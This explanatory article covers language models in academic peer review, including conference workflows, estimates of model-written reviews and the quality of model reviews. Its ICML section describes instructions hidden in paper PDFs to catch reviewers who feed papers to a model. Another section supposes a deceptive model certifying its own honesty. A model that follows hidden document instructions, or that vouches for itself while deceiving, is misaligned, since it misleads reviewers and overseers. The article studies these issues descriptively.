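# Language models as reviewers of AI research, including research on their own safety

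## What do language models do in peer review, literature screening and grant review?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short) are systems trained on text to read and write language, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Researchers now use them to polish reviews, summarise papers, screen search results for literature reviews and help sort grant applications. One large AI conference had a model review every paper that reached its full review stage. Some AI developers also ask their models to check the developer's own safety reports, so a model judges work about itself or a closely related model.

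When ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, changed its submission rules for 2027, it listed several purposes of peer review. Reviewing helps researchers find the results that deserve attention, pushes authors to improve their work, helps outsiders judge which results to credit, and gives institutions a rough signal for allocating jobs, grants and computing time. Reviewers judge a paper on its correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) and its significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). Correctness is mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance depends on a research community's taste. A model might do much of the checking well and still judge significance poorly, so it matters which of the two tasks a reviewer delegates to it.

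### One paper's path through a conference

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. For example, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked for abstracts for its January 2026 conference, AAAI-26, by 25 July 2025 and full papers in early August, with the authors' names removed (AAAI, 2025). Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers were not supposed to learn each other's identities.

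Software then matched 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers, using a method described in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It compared the text of each paper with each reviewer's past work and gave each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. Reviewers also bid on papers, and the software raised the score to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A similarity of 0.5 became about 0.84 for an eager reviewer and practically zero for an unwilling one. The software then searched for the assignments with the highest total score, within limits on each reviewer's load and with penalties for assignments that made favours more likely. The new method created no cases of two reviewers bidding on and receiving each other's papers, whereas the previous year's method would have created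 950.

In the first phase of AAAI's review, each paper went to three reviewers. Reviewers write down a paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, for example, they scored papers from 1 to 6 and their own confidence from 1 to 5 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). AAAI rejected papers with bad enough first reviews in September, without giving the authors a chance to reply. The remaining papers received additional reviewers, who could not see the earlier reviews until they had submitted their own. In October the authors had a week to answer every review. The reviewers then discussed the paper in light of the reply, and AAAI scheduled final decisions for 8 November.

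Reviewers only advise on whether a conference should accept a paper. An official called the area chair reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. At ICML the area chair also recruits and follows up with reviewers, leads the discussion and writes a meta-review, a short text that weighs the reviews against each other. More senior officials settle the borderline cases. AAAI splits the job between a senior programme committee member, who handles the individual paper, and an area chair above them. Conferences reject most papers; ICML 2026 accepted 26.6% of its submissions.

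### More papers than reviewers

This system developed when conferences received far fewer submissions. NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

AAAI-26 was larger still, though its size depends on when one counts. Authors registered more than 30,000 abstracts. The proceedings, AAAI's *Vol. 40 No. 47* (2026), report nearly 29,000 main-track submissions and over 75,000 authors. Roughly 23,000 papers remained after the organisers removed those that broke submission rules, nearly twice as many as AAAI reviewed the year before. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by the programme chairs Jenkins and Taylor (2026),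 reports nearly 26,000 papers and around 70,000 authors. The conference needed a committee of over 28,000 people, almost three times the size of the previous one.

Conferences find that many people partly by requiring authors to review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. These authors are called reciprocal reviewers, and one of the three first-phase reviewers of each AAAI-26 paper was a reciprocal reviewer. At ICML 2026, authors had to nominate a qualified author of each paper as a reviewer, with some exemptions, and anyone with four or more papers had to serve in some role, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. If someone neglected this duty, the organisers could desk-reject all their papers, meaning reject them without a full review or regardless of one. ICML aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers. It asked reviewers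 to have research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two published papers as a primary author.

Reciprocal reviewing makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers, but only where the authors are qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted those they reviewed at about half the rate of other papers. They attribute this to the field's fast growth, which has left it with more newcomers than experts, and to AI tools, which now let people produce something that looks like a paper without understanding its claims. For 2027, ICLR therefore limits each author to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. An author on three or more papers must review at least six.

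A reviewer who is required to review six papers by a deadline has an obvious reason to use a chatbot. Kim and colleagues asked ICML reviewers about possibly inappropriate use of language models. Those who admitted to some often blamed workload and time pressure, and many also said they had not known which uses were appropriate.

### Screening abstracts and sorting proposals

Literature screening and grant review resemble peer review in that there are many documents and few people qualified to read them. Researchers doing a systematic review try to find every study that bears on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. They search databases with broad terms, which can return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. To screen these, two people usually read each title and abstract independently and mark the record for inclusion or exclusion. They settle their disagreements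 before anyone reads the remaining papers in full. A model can serve as one of the two screeners, rank the records by likely relevance, or make the decision alone.

Funders select proposals in a similar way. Staff check that a proposal is eligible and find people competent to judge it. Those people write assessments and give scores, then a panel ranks the proposals, and the funder supports them in order until the money runs out. A model might match proposals to reviewers, summarise them for the panel, or pick out weak ones for early rejection. Early rejection is by far the most consequential of these uses, because the proposal may never reach an expert.

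### From polishing prose to giving the score

Reviewers use language models for anything from minor edits to the whole review. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 662 of 1,311 ICML reviewers said they had used one at some point. Of these, 73.8% had used it to edit or polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to go through related work. Reviewers can still form their own opinion in all three uses, although one who relies on a bad summary will be judging an inaccurate account of the paper.

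Reviewers also use models for tasks closer to judging the paper. In 2026, ICML ran two policies side by side, one that banned models and one that allowed limited help. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness and 22.8% had it expand notes into full text. Some used it in ways ICML had told them not to: to brainstorm feedback or questions (24.2%), to draft an outline or parts of the review (16.2%), or to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). One respondent admitted they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Such influence is hard to detect from outside because the reviewer enters the score either way.

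Among area chairs, 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used models too, mostly to polish their writing or combine the views of several reviewers. They may not have known whether this was allowed. ICML published a rule against any use of generative AI in area chairs' work, but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance.

A model can also give reviewers feedback on their drafts. An automated system did this at ICLR 2025, and 27% of the reviewers who received its suggestions revised their reviews. The person is still the author of such a review. Model involvement is greatest in a model-written review, where a model mainly produces the text rather than polishing what a person wrote. An early test of the idea, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers.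 AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) lists this study first among the works that informed its own reviewing system.

### Undisclosed use and official use

An area chair may receive a model-written review because a reviewer pasted the paper into a chatbot and submitted the result as their own, or because the conference commissioned the review and labeled it as model-written.

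AAAI-26 officially included a language model in its review process. AAAI (2025) announced in advance that the model would write a supplementary review in the first phase and summarise the reviewers' discussion for the senior committee member. The system gave no scores or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, and authors could answer its review as they would any other. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that it produced one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, and that survey respondents preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria. AAAI is repeating the pilot for its 2027 conference, but reviewers will see the model's review only after submitting their own, which should make it harder to copy.

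AAAI uses a language model in its official review system, but it tells reviewers not to put papers, or parts of papers, into a model themselves, because the system might disclose the text to other users. Reviewers may use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content. These policies are more consistent than they seem, because the provider of the official system guaranteed AAAI that submissions would stay private and would not be used to train future models. AAAI has no such guarantee for whatever chatbot a reviewer uses.

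Reviewers who don't disclose using a model may still have used it in a permitted way. In 2026, ICLR required people to disclose any use of a model, so a reviewer could break the rule just by not disclosing a harmless use. By contrast, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under ICML's total ban said they had used a model anyway.

An area chair who knows that a model wrote one of four reviews can weigh that review accordingly. But if three reviewers have each consulted the same model without disclosing it, the area chair may mistake their agreement for strong evidence, when it is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

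### When the work under review is about AI safety

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making a system behave as its developers and users intend. AAAI has a separate track for such papers, and its 2027 call gives a fair picture of the field. The call covers red-teaming (attacking a system to find out how it fails) and mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what a model computes internally). It also covers scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some use. The track's page also lists broader questions, such as how alignment changes when many AI systems and human organisations act together.

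Much of the evidence about the most capable models appears outside conferences, in system cards. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Its alignment assessment covers whether the model behaves as the developer intends. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the developer writes the document and chooses what goes into it, and no area chair can reject it. A critical reader is therefore more useful for a system card than for a conference paper, which several people will read anyway.

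Suppose that a system card for a new GPT model reports that the model does not deceive its users, and that someone asks a model whether the evidence supports this. It matters a good deal which model they ask:

- **Another developer's model**, say Claude. It comes from a different training process and has no obvious tie to the result. Its errors may still resemble GPT's to some extent, since developers train on much of the same public text.
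- **A relative**, such as an older GPT. This is a same-family reviewer, a model from the same developer's line as the one whose output or safety is in question. Relatives are likely to share training data and methods, so a kind of flaw that one overlooks the other may overlook as well.
- **The model itself.** If the new GPT does deceive its users, the reassuring verdict on its honesty comes from the deceiver.

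The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A developer might use an unfinished version of the new model, which is nearly the same model, or the finished model with different instructions, which is still the same model. Double-blind review does not help either, because it hides who wrote a paper, but a paper on the safety of a particular model normally has to name that model.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false positives

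Sensitivity, false positive rate and specificity measure how well a program detects model-written reviews, a screener finds relevant abstracts or a reviewer identifies flawed safety claims. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 reviews, of which a model wrote 100 and people wrote 900. A detector flags 90 of the model-written reviews and 9 of the human ones. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it catches, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, is 9 out of 900, or 1%. Its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%.

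None of these figures is the chance that a flagged review is model-written, which also depends on the share of reviews that models wrote. In the example, 90 of the 99 flagged reviews are model-written. If models had written only 10 of the 1,000 reviews, the same detector would catch 9 of them and flag about 10 of the 990 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the task. A conference that punishes people for flagged reviews needs a very low false positive rate, even if it misses many model-written reviews. Someone screening abstracts needs a very low false negative rate, because a wrongly included record takes only a few minutes to read, while a wrongly excluded study may never be found.

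## How many reviews do language models write, and how is that measured?

Estimates for recent AI conferences run from about 1% of reviews to more than half. Much of that spread arises because researchers counted different things. Some estimated how much of a conference's review text came from a model. Others classified reviews one at a time, hid a test in the papers, or surveyed the reviewers. Probably only a survey will count someone who has a chatbot explain a theorem and then writes the review alone.

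### Estimating the share for a whole collection

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection models wrote without deciding who wrote any particular review. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for the first AI conferences whose reviewing took place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They treated the sentences in a conference's reviews as a mixture:

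P = (1 − a)P_human + aP_model

The aim is to find a, the share of sentences that came from a model. P_human is the probability of a given sentence in reviews by people, and P_model is its probability in reviews by a model.

The researchers used about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022 as the human sample. For the model sample, they prompted a model with papers and the conference's review questions and collected its answers. They then measured how often each adjective, excluding technical terms, appeared in sentences from each sample. From these frequencies they could calculate how probable any new sentence was under P_human and under P_model. They estimated a by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the whole new collection most probable.

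Suppose, for example, that "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by people and in 10 of every 1,000 by a model. If it appears in 1.9 of every 1,000 sentences in a new set of reviews, then a is (1.9 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 10%. An estimate from one word would be very noisy, so the method uses all the adjectives together. In the actual ICLR 2024 reviews, the chance of finding "commendable" in a sentence rose 9.8-fold, and that of "meticulous" rose 34.7-fold.

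To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed old human reviews with model-written ones in known proportions, from 0% to 25%. Their estimates of the proportion were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. On the real reviews, they estimated that the share of model text rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% at ICLR 2024, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, and from 2.4% to 6.5% at the robotics conference CoRL 2023. The true figure before ChatGPT was presumably near zero, so the starting values give an idea of the error. The highest estimate was 16.9%, for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2023, but they had no earlier EMNLP reviews for comparison. The share did not rise significantly at 15 journals of the Nature group.

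These are shares of sentences. An estimate of 10% could mean that models wrote a tenth of the reviews outright or that they wrote a tenth of every review. The method also can't distinguish a reviewer who had no opinion from one who had a model write up their notes. When Liang and colleagues reduced old reviews to bullet points and had a model expand them, the result looked like model text. Proofreading by a model barely changed the estimate. The researchers found more model text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in those with low stated confidence, and in those from reviewers who replied less in the discussion. This is consistent with reviewers being hurried, though people who are short of time may write such reviews with or without a model.

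*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that another group found some AI assistance in at least 15.8% of the same ICLR 2024 reviews. This doesn't conflict with the 10.6% figure for sentences, because a review counts as assisted even if a model wrote only a few of its sentences.

Word frequencies also become less reliable as evidence over time. New models overuse different words, and people who read a lot of model text may pick up its vocabulary. Anyone repeating the exercise today would need new samples from current models, as well as recent human reviews that are certain to be free of model text, which are no longer easy to find.

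### Classifying reviews one at a time

An alternative is to run a detector on every review and count the flags. In 2024 this was less accurate than the method of Liang and colleagues, which had an error of 1.8 percentage points on the ICLR test mixtures, compared with 6.2 for the best detector they tried. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* tested 18 detectors on a collection of 788,984 model-written reviews, and some of them mistook up to 40% of such reviews for human work. The leading commercial detectors have since become much better.

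One of these comes from the company Pangram, which ran it on the public reviews of ICLR 2026 and described the analysis in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). The detector, EditLens, estimates how heavily a model has edited a text and assigns the text to one of five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which reuses these labels, gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, so the share is 21%. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports the other classes as 43% fully human-written, 22% lightly edited, 9% moderately edited and 4% heavily edited.

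Pangram sells the detector, and the same post urges conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But the company ran a sensible control by applying EditLens to the ICLR 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. EditLens classed about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. At similar error rates, only a few of the 15,899 could be purely human reviews.

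The control doesn't show how the detector labels reviews that a person and a model wrote together, which have become common since 2022. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this independently in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started from 3,499 reviews written between 2013 and 2017. For the same papers, they had several models write reviews from scratch, expand the key points of a human review, or polish a human review without changing its content. Pangram's current product, which uses EditLens, labels each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table gives the share it labelled "AI". For the expanded and polished reviews, the figures come from the harder of two test sets.

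| How the review came about | Share Pangram labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it from the paper | 98.3% |
| A model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% |
| A person wrote it alone | 0% |

GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, caught 95.8% of the reviews that language models wrote from scratch, while the best free detector caught only about 70%. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% of the purely human reviews. Those human reviews are old and public, so the companies may have trained their detectors on them, which would make the 0% and 1% false-positive rates too low.

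The 3.1% figure varied with the model that did the polishing, from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for a Qwen model. When the polishing instructions let the model add points of its own, Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews "AI", though for some of these the label is arguably fair.

Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably overstates the share of fully AI-generated reviews, since it may include many that began with a person's own assessment. In their test, the model expanded key points averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679 words. Such reviews are still model-written in the sense used here, because a model produced most of the text, even if a person supplied the judgement. The 21% is therefore a fairly good estimate of how many reviews are model-written, but a poor estimate of how many reviewers left the judgement to a model.

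Emi argues that reviewers let models do the thinking, because reviews with more model involvement gave higher scores on average. Emi reasons that the scores would have been the same if reviewers had used models only to reword their own opinions. But reviewers who choose to use a model may already be less experienced, more rushed or more generous than those who don't. Comparing averages can't show whether the higher scores came from the models or from these differences between reviewers.

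### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct its count. The detector flags some model-written reviews correctly and some human ones by mistake, so

flagged share = sensitivity × a + false positive rate × (1 − a)

where a is now the true share of model-written reviews. Solving for a gives

a = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

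If the detector behind the ICLR figure (20.97% before rounding) has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected share is a = (0.2097 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 22.4%. Models would then have written about 17,000 reviews. The detector would have missed 1,700 of these and wrongly flagged about 590 human reviews. The corrected share is close to the raw one because these errors partly cancel out. With the rates that Saha and colleagues measured, a sensitivity of 98.3% for reviews that models wrote from scratch and a false positive rate of 0% for purely human reviews, the corrected share is 21.3%.

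A conference-wide estimate can be quite accurate even when hundreds of individual flags are wrong, because the errors can cancel out in the total. That does not protect a reviewer who is wrongly flagged and faces punishment. Saha and colleagues note that a false positive rate of 3% would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews.

The formula assumes that every review is either model-written or human, and the result changes much more if some reviews are mixed. Suppose that at ICLR, reviewers had a model expand their own notes in 10% of reviews and polish their text in another 30%. These shares are invented, but not far-fetched given what reviewers say about their habits. At the rates in the table, Pangram would label about 7,000 of the expanded reviews and 700 of the polished ones "AI". That would leave about 8,200 flagged reviews that a model wrote from scratch,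 or about 11% of all reviews. Uncertainty about how reviewers use models therefore affects the estimate far more than the detector's error rate on purely human text does.

The ICLR organisers used detectors more cautiously. According to their retrospective (ICLR, 2026), they ran two on every review and flagged a review to area chairs only if both classed it as entirely model-generated. Requiring both to agree lowers the false positive rate but misses more cases. Area chairs were to treat a flag, like extreme shortness, as one sign that a review might be poor. The retrospective doesn't give the share of reviews that both detectors flagged, so it can't be used to check Pangram's 21%.

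### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by ICML organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the conference tested for reviewers who had agreed to the stricter of its two policies, a ban on language models, and then broken it. The test did not rely on a detector of this kind.

They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, where a model would read it but a person would not see it, to include both phrases in the review. Software searched each review for that paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

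The random draw protects honest reviewers. A detector that looks for typical model style will repeatedly flag anyone who naturally writes that way. Rao and colleagues, who developed the method, wanted a false positive rate that doesn't depend on how people write. Because the organisers draw the phrases at random, even a reviewer with a very odd vocabulary is unlikely to use the two phrases drawn for the paper under review.

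The dictionary also has to be large. In one of the schemes that Rao and colleagues tested, the hidden instruction specified the first five words of the review, with 1,200 possible openings. A person would write the specified opening by chance at most once in 1,200 reviews, but over the roughly 53,000 ICML reviews under the ban, that could produce up to 44 false matches. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains more than 14 billion pairs. If an honest review happens to contain eight of these phrases, which make 28 pairs, its chance of containing the pair drawn for its paper is about 1 in 500 million. If all 53,000 reviews were like this, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000.

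ICML's own calculation gave the same figure, 0.0001. This is the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false accusation in the whole batch. It is a much stricter standard than an ordinary false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human reviews would be expected to make about five false accusations in a batch of 53,000.

The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because the test had flagged more than half of what each had written. ICML desk-rejected every paper whose designated reciprocal reviewer had been flagged, a total of 497 papers, or about 2% of all submissions. Some of these papers had already received a full set of reviews.

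The 497 papers were linked to 398 reciprocal reviewers, though some copies of the announcement by Agarwal and colleagues give the number as 506. That figure, from the first version of the post, counted all flagged reviewers, including 108 who were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. The organisers corrected it on 26 March 2026, and Kim and colleagues also give 398 in their later study of the conference.

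The 795 reviews are about 1% of all ICML reviews and 1.5% of those under the ban. The count is a lower bound on violations because it includes a review only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instruction, and both phrases reached the submitted text. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Dividing by 0.8 to account for this would raise the 1.5% to at most about 1.9%, but would not correct for the other two conditions. Reviewers who pasted in only their own draft for polishing also broke the ban, but the test could not detect this. The test was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only some of the most careless cases.

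Reviewers who were allowed limited use of language models help show how much the test misses. ICML also hid phrases in the papers they reviewed, without punishing anyone for a match, and flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews. Nearly all the reviewers in this group who answered a survey said they had used a model.

### Asking the reviewers

A survey can cover uses of AI that leave no trace in a review's text. In a 2025 survey by Frontiers, which publishes journals in many fields, more than half of researchers said they had used AI while reviewing. This figure counts researchers rather than reviews, so someone who once used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph counts the same as someone who uses it to write entire reviews.

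The ICML survey is more informative because it covers a single round of reviewing, and Kim and colleagues know what the rules allowed. Among reviewers with limited permission, 91.5% reported using a model, compared with 22.5% under the ban, and 36.5% reported at least one use that their policy explicitly ruled out. ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools that reviewers named, Claude for 22.6% and Gemini for 15.3%. If two reviewers of a paper both consulted a model, there is a fair chance that they used the same company's.

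People may not admit to breaking a rule, even in an anonymous survey, and ICML didn't survey the reviewers it had already caught, roughly 1–2% of the total. Only 1,311 of nearly 18,000 reviewers answered, and conscientious ones were overrepresented. Of those who answered the question about awards, 41% had received ICML's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Weighting the answers to correct for this changed the result only from 22.5% to 23.3%, but it can't correct for any tendency of rule-breakers to ignore the survey. The survey also took place in July, more than two months after the decisions, and almost a tenth of respondents said they were unsure which policy they had been under.

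### Why the ICLR and ICML figures cannot be compared

Pangram's 21% at ICLR and ICML's 1% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that ICML's ban worked or that its reviewers are more honest. Pangram counted reviews that read as if a model had written them, regardless of what the reviewer was allowed to do. ICML counted reviews that contained two planted phrases, and acted only on those from people who had promised not to use a model. Pangram's method catches nearly all fully model-written reviews, while ICML's catches an unknown and probably small fraction of model use.

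Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of the ICML reviews, which allows a better comparison. Some reviewers were willing to work under either policy, and ICML randomly split a group of them between the two. The Pangram figures in the table are based on 500 reviews from each half of that group. The other figures cover all reviews or all survey answers under each policy.

| Method at ICML 2026 | Under the ban | With limited permission |
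|---|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases appear in the review | 1.5% of reviews | 2.9% of reviews |
| Reviewer reports using a model | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram classes the review as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% of reviews | 64.6% of reviews |

Pangram's results for ICLR and ICML look similar. It found some model involvement in 57% of ICLR reviews, which lies between the two ICML figures. The comparison is rough because Pangram sorted the ICLR reviews into five classes and the ICML reviews into three, but it shows no sign of a twentyfold difference between the conferences.

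The ban did have some effect. These reviewers were assigned to a policy at random, so the gap of about 13 percentage points between the two Pangram figures is hard to explain except by the policy. The gap is also more reliable than either figure alone, because a detector that is somewhat too strict or too lenient will err in the same direction in both groups.

The survey and the detector disagree. Where limited use was permitted, more people reported using a model than Pangram detected in the reviews, as one would expect, since much of the use was for help understanding the paper. Where use was banned, Pangram's figure is more than twice the self-reported one. Part of the difference may come from detector error. Pangram's good results on human reviews come from texts written before ChatGPT, and ICML's ban exempted inadvertent use of models inside ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, which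 might make a review look mixed. Even so, only a very high error rate would explain the whole gap. The 22.5% figure is probably too low, and models were probably used in well over a quarter of the reviews for which ICML had banned them.

### Figures from later in 2026

The detector figures from NeurIPS 2026 are for papers, not reviews. NeurIPS ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, and 273 of them (28.2%) scored 100%. The score is the share of text windows in which Pangram finds AI-generated text, so 100% means substantial AI use throughout the paper, not that a model wrote every word. NeurIPS rejected 178 of the submissions.

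NeurIPS may provide more evidence on how many reviews models write. Nihar Shah, one of the developers of ICML's hidden-phrase test, told The Transmitter, in *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, that he had shared the method with the NeurIPS team. Any count from it will be harder to interpret than ICML's, because far more reviewers now know about such tests, and some respondents to the ICML survey already called the technique obsolete. Kim and colleagues note that NeurIPS is also running an experiment in which volunteers review without a model, with free use of one, or with a structured form of assistance. If the volunteers keep to their assigned condition, the experiment could produce a large set of current reviews for which researchers know how much a model contributed, something all the present estimates lack.

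## How good are reviews written by language models?

Researchers judge model-written reviews in four main ways. They compare the model's scores with those of human reviewers, count the criticisms the two share, ask readers to rate the reviews, or plant errors in papers and count how many the model finds. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 rated the quality of reviews by another model, Qwen3-VL, far above that of human reviews, although Qwen3-VL's scores were almost unrelated to which papers the human reviewers liked.

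Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for judging a model's reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two NeurIPS committees decided independently on the same papers in 2014, they disagreed on about 25% of them. Because the conference rejected most papers, the committees disagreed much more about which ones to accept. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one committee would have rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted. Even a model that agreed perfectly with one committee would often have disagreed with the other.

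### Scores for weak papers

Language models tend to score papers too generously, especially weak ones. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. They told it to be critical and, for each possible score, gave it an example paper that every human reviewer had given that score. Its scores still averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 received about 2.5 points more from the model, while those with a human average of 7.5 received slightly less.

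Zhu and colleagues also found that if ICLR had accepted every paper the model scored at 5 or above, it would have accepted 479 of the 500 rejected papers in the sample. This is less bad than it sounds, because ICLR allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 that year. The model could reject a paper only by giving it a 1 or a 3, which it rarely did. A higher cutoff would have rejected more weak papers, but also some good ones.

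The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5-mini gave 50% of papers an 8 when it had the example papers and 66% an 8 when it didn't. When the researchers told it to be a tough evaluator, it gave 7% an 8 and 73% a 6. The tougher instruction lowered the scores but gave most papers the same one, which is little help to an area chair choosing between them.

If a model only inflated scores, say by adding two points to every paper, an area chair could easily correct for it by subtracting the points or using the ranking instead. It matters more whether better papers get higher scores, and the models differ a lot in this. Fichtl and colleagues tested three of them on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, using the versions that the human reviewers had seen. The human reviewers gave these papers 4.3 on average, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and both Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores had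 a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.13 for Qwen3-VL and −0.01 for Llama 4 Scout, neither distinguishable from zero.

GPT-5 also scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, about half the 1.53-point gap in human reviewers' scores. This comparison slightly favors the human reviewers, because the area chairs saw their scores before making recommendations.

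Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, distinguished even less between strong and weak papers. Human reviewers' average scores at ICLR 2026 ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The two models, given only the text of the same papers, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Half of these reviews described figures that the models had not received.

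A model's criticisms may contain more information about a paper's quality than the score it gives. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, counted the comments that several systems made on strong and weak papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model check a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. With GPT-5.5, it made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

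The result is good, but the task was easy because the researchers compared extremes, such as the most cited papers with rejected papers that never appeared anywhere. Area chairs spend much of their effort on papers in between. The papers were also from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have recognised some of the famous ones from their training data.

### Do models make the same criticisms as people?

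Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. Fichtl and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with newer models. They used GPT-5.5 to split each review into separate concerns, pooled the weaknesses that a paper's human reviewers had raised, and calculated what share of the pool each review covered. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the pool, while a human reviewer covered 27% of what the other reviewers had raised.

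Much of GPT-5's advantage came from writing more. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for people, and it raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11. When the researchers allowed it only as many concerns as a typical human reviewer raised, it did about as well as people. They averaged over every possible selection of that many concerns, which is equivalent to picking them at random. A model that could rank its concerns by importance would do better.

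GPT-5 was more likely to match people's important concerns than their minor ones. It covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of the recommended changes and 12% of the minor concerns. Agreement was lower on 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, where GPT-5 covered 33% of the pool of concerns and a human reviewer covered 14%.

A concern that only the model raised could be a real problem that the human reviewers missed or a mistake by the model, so overlap can't show whether the many extra concerns are correct. Overlap does help show what people and models tend to notice. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the comments that human reviewers and three AI systems made on 70 papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on experiments, specific claims, notation and mathematics.

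### The AAAI-26 pilot

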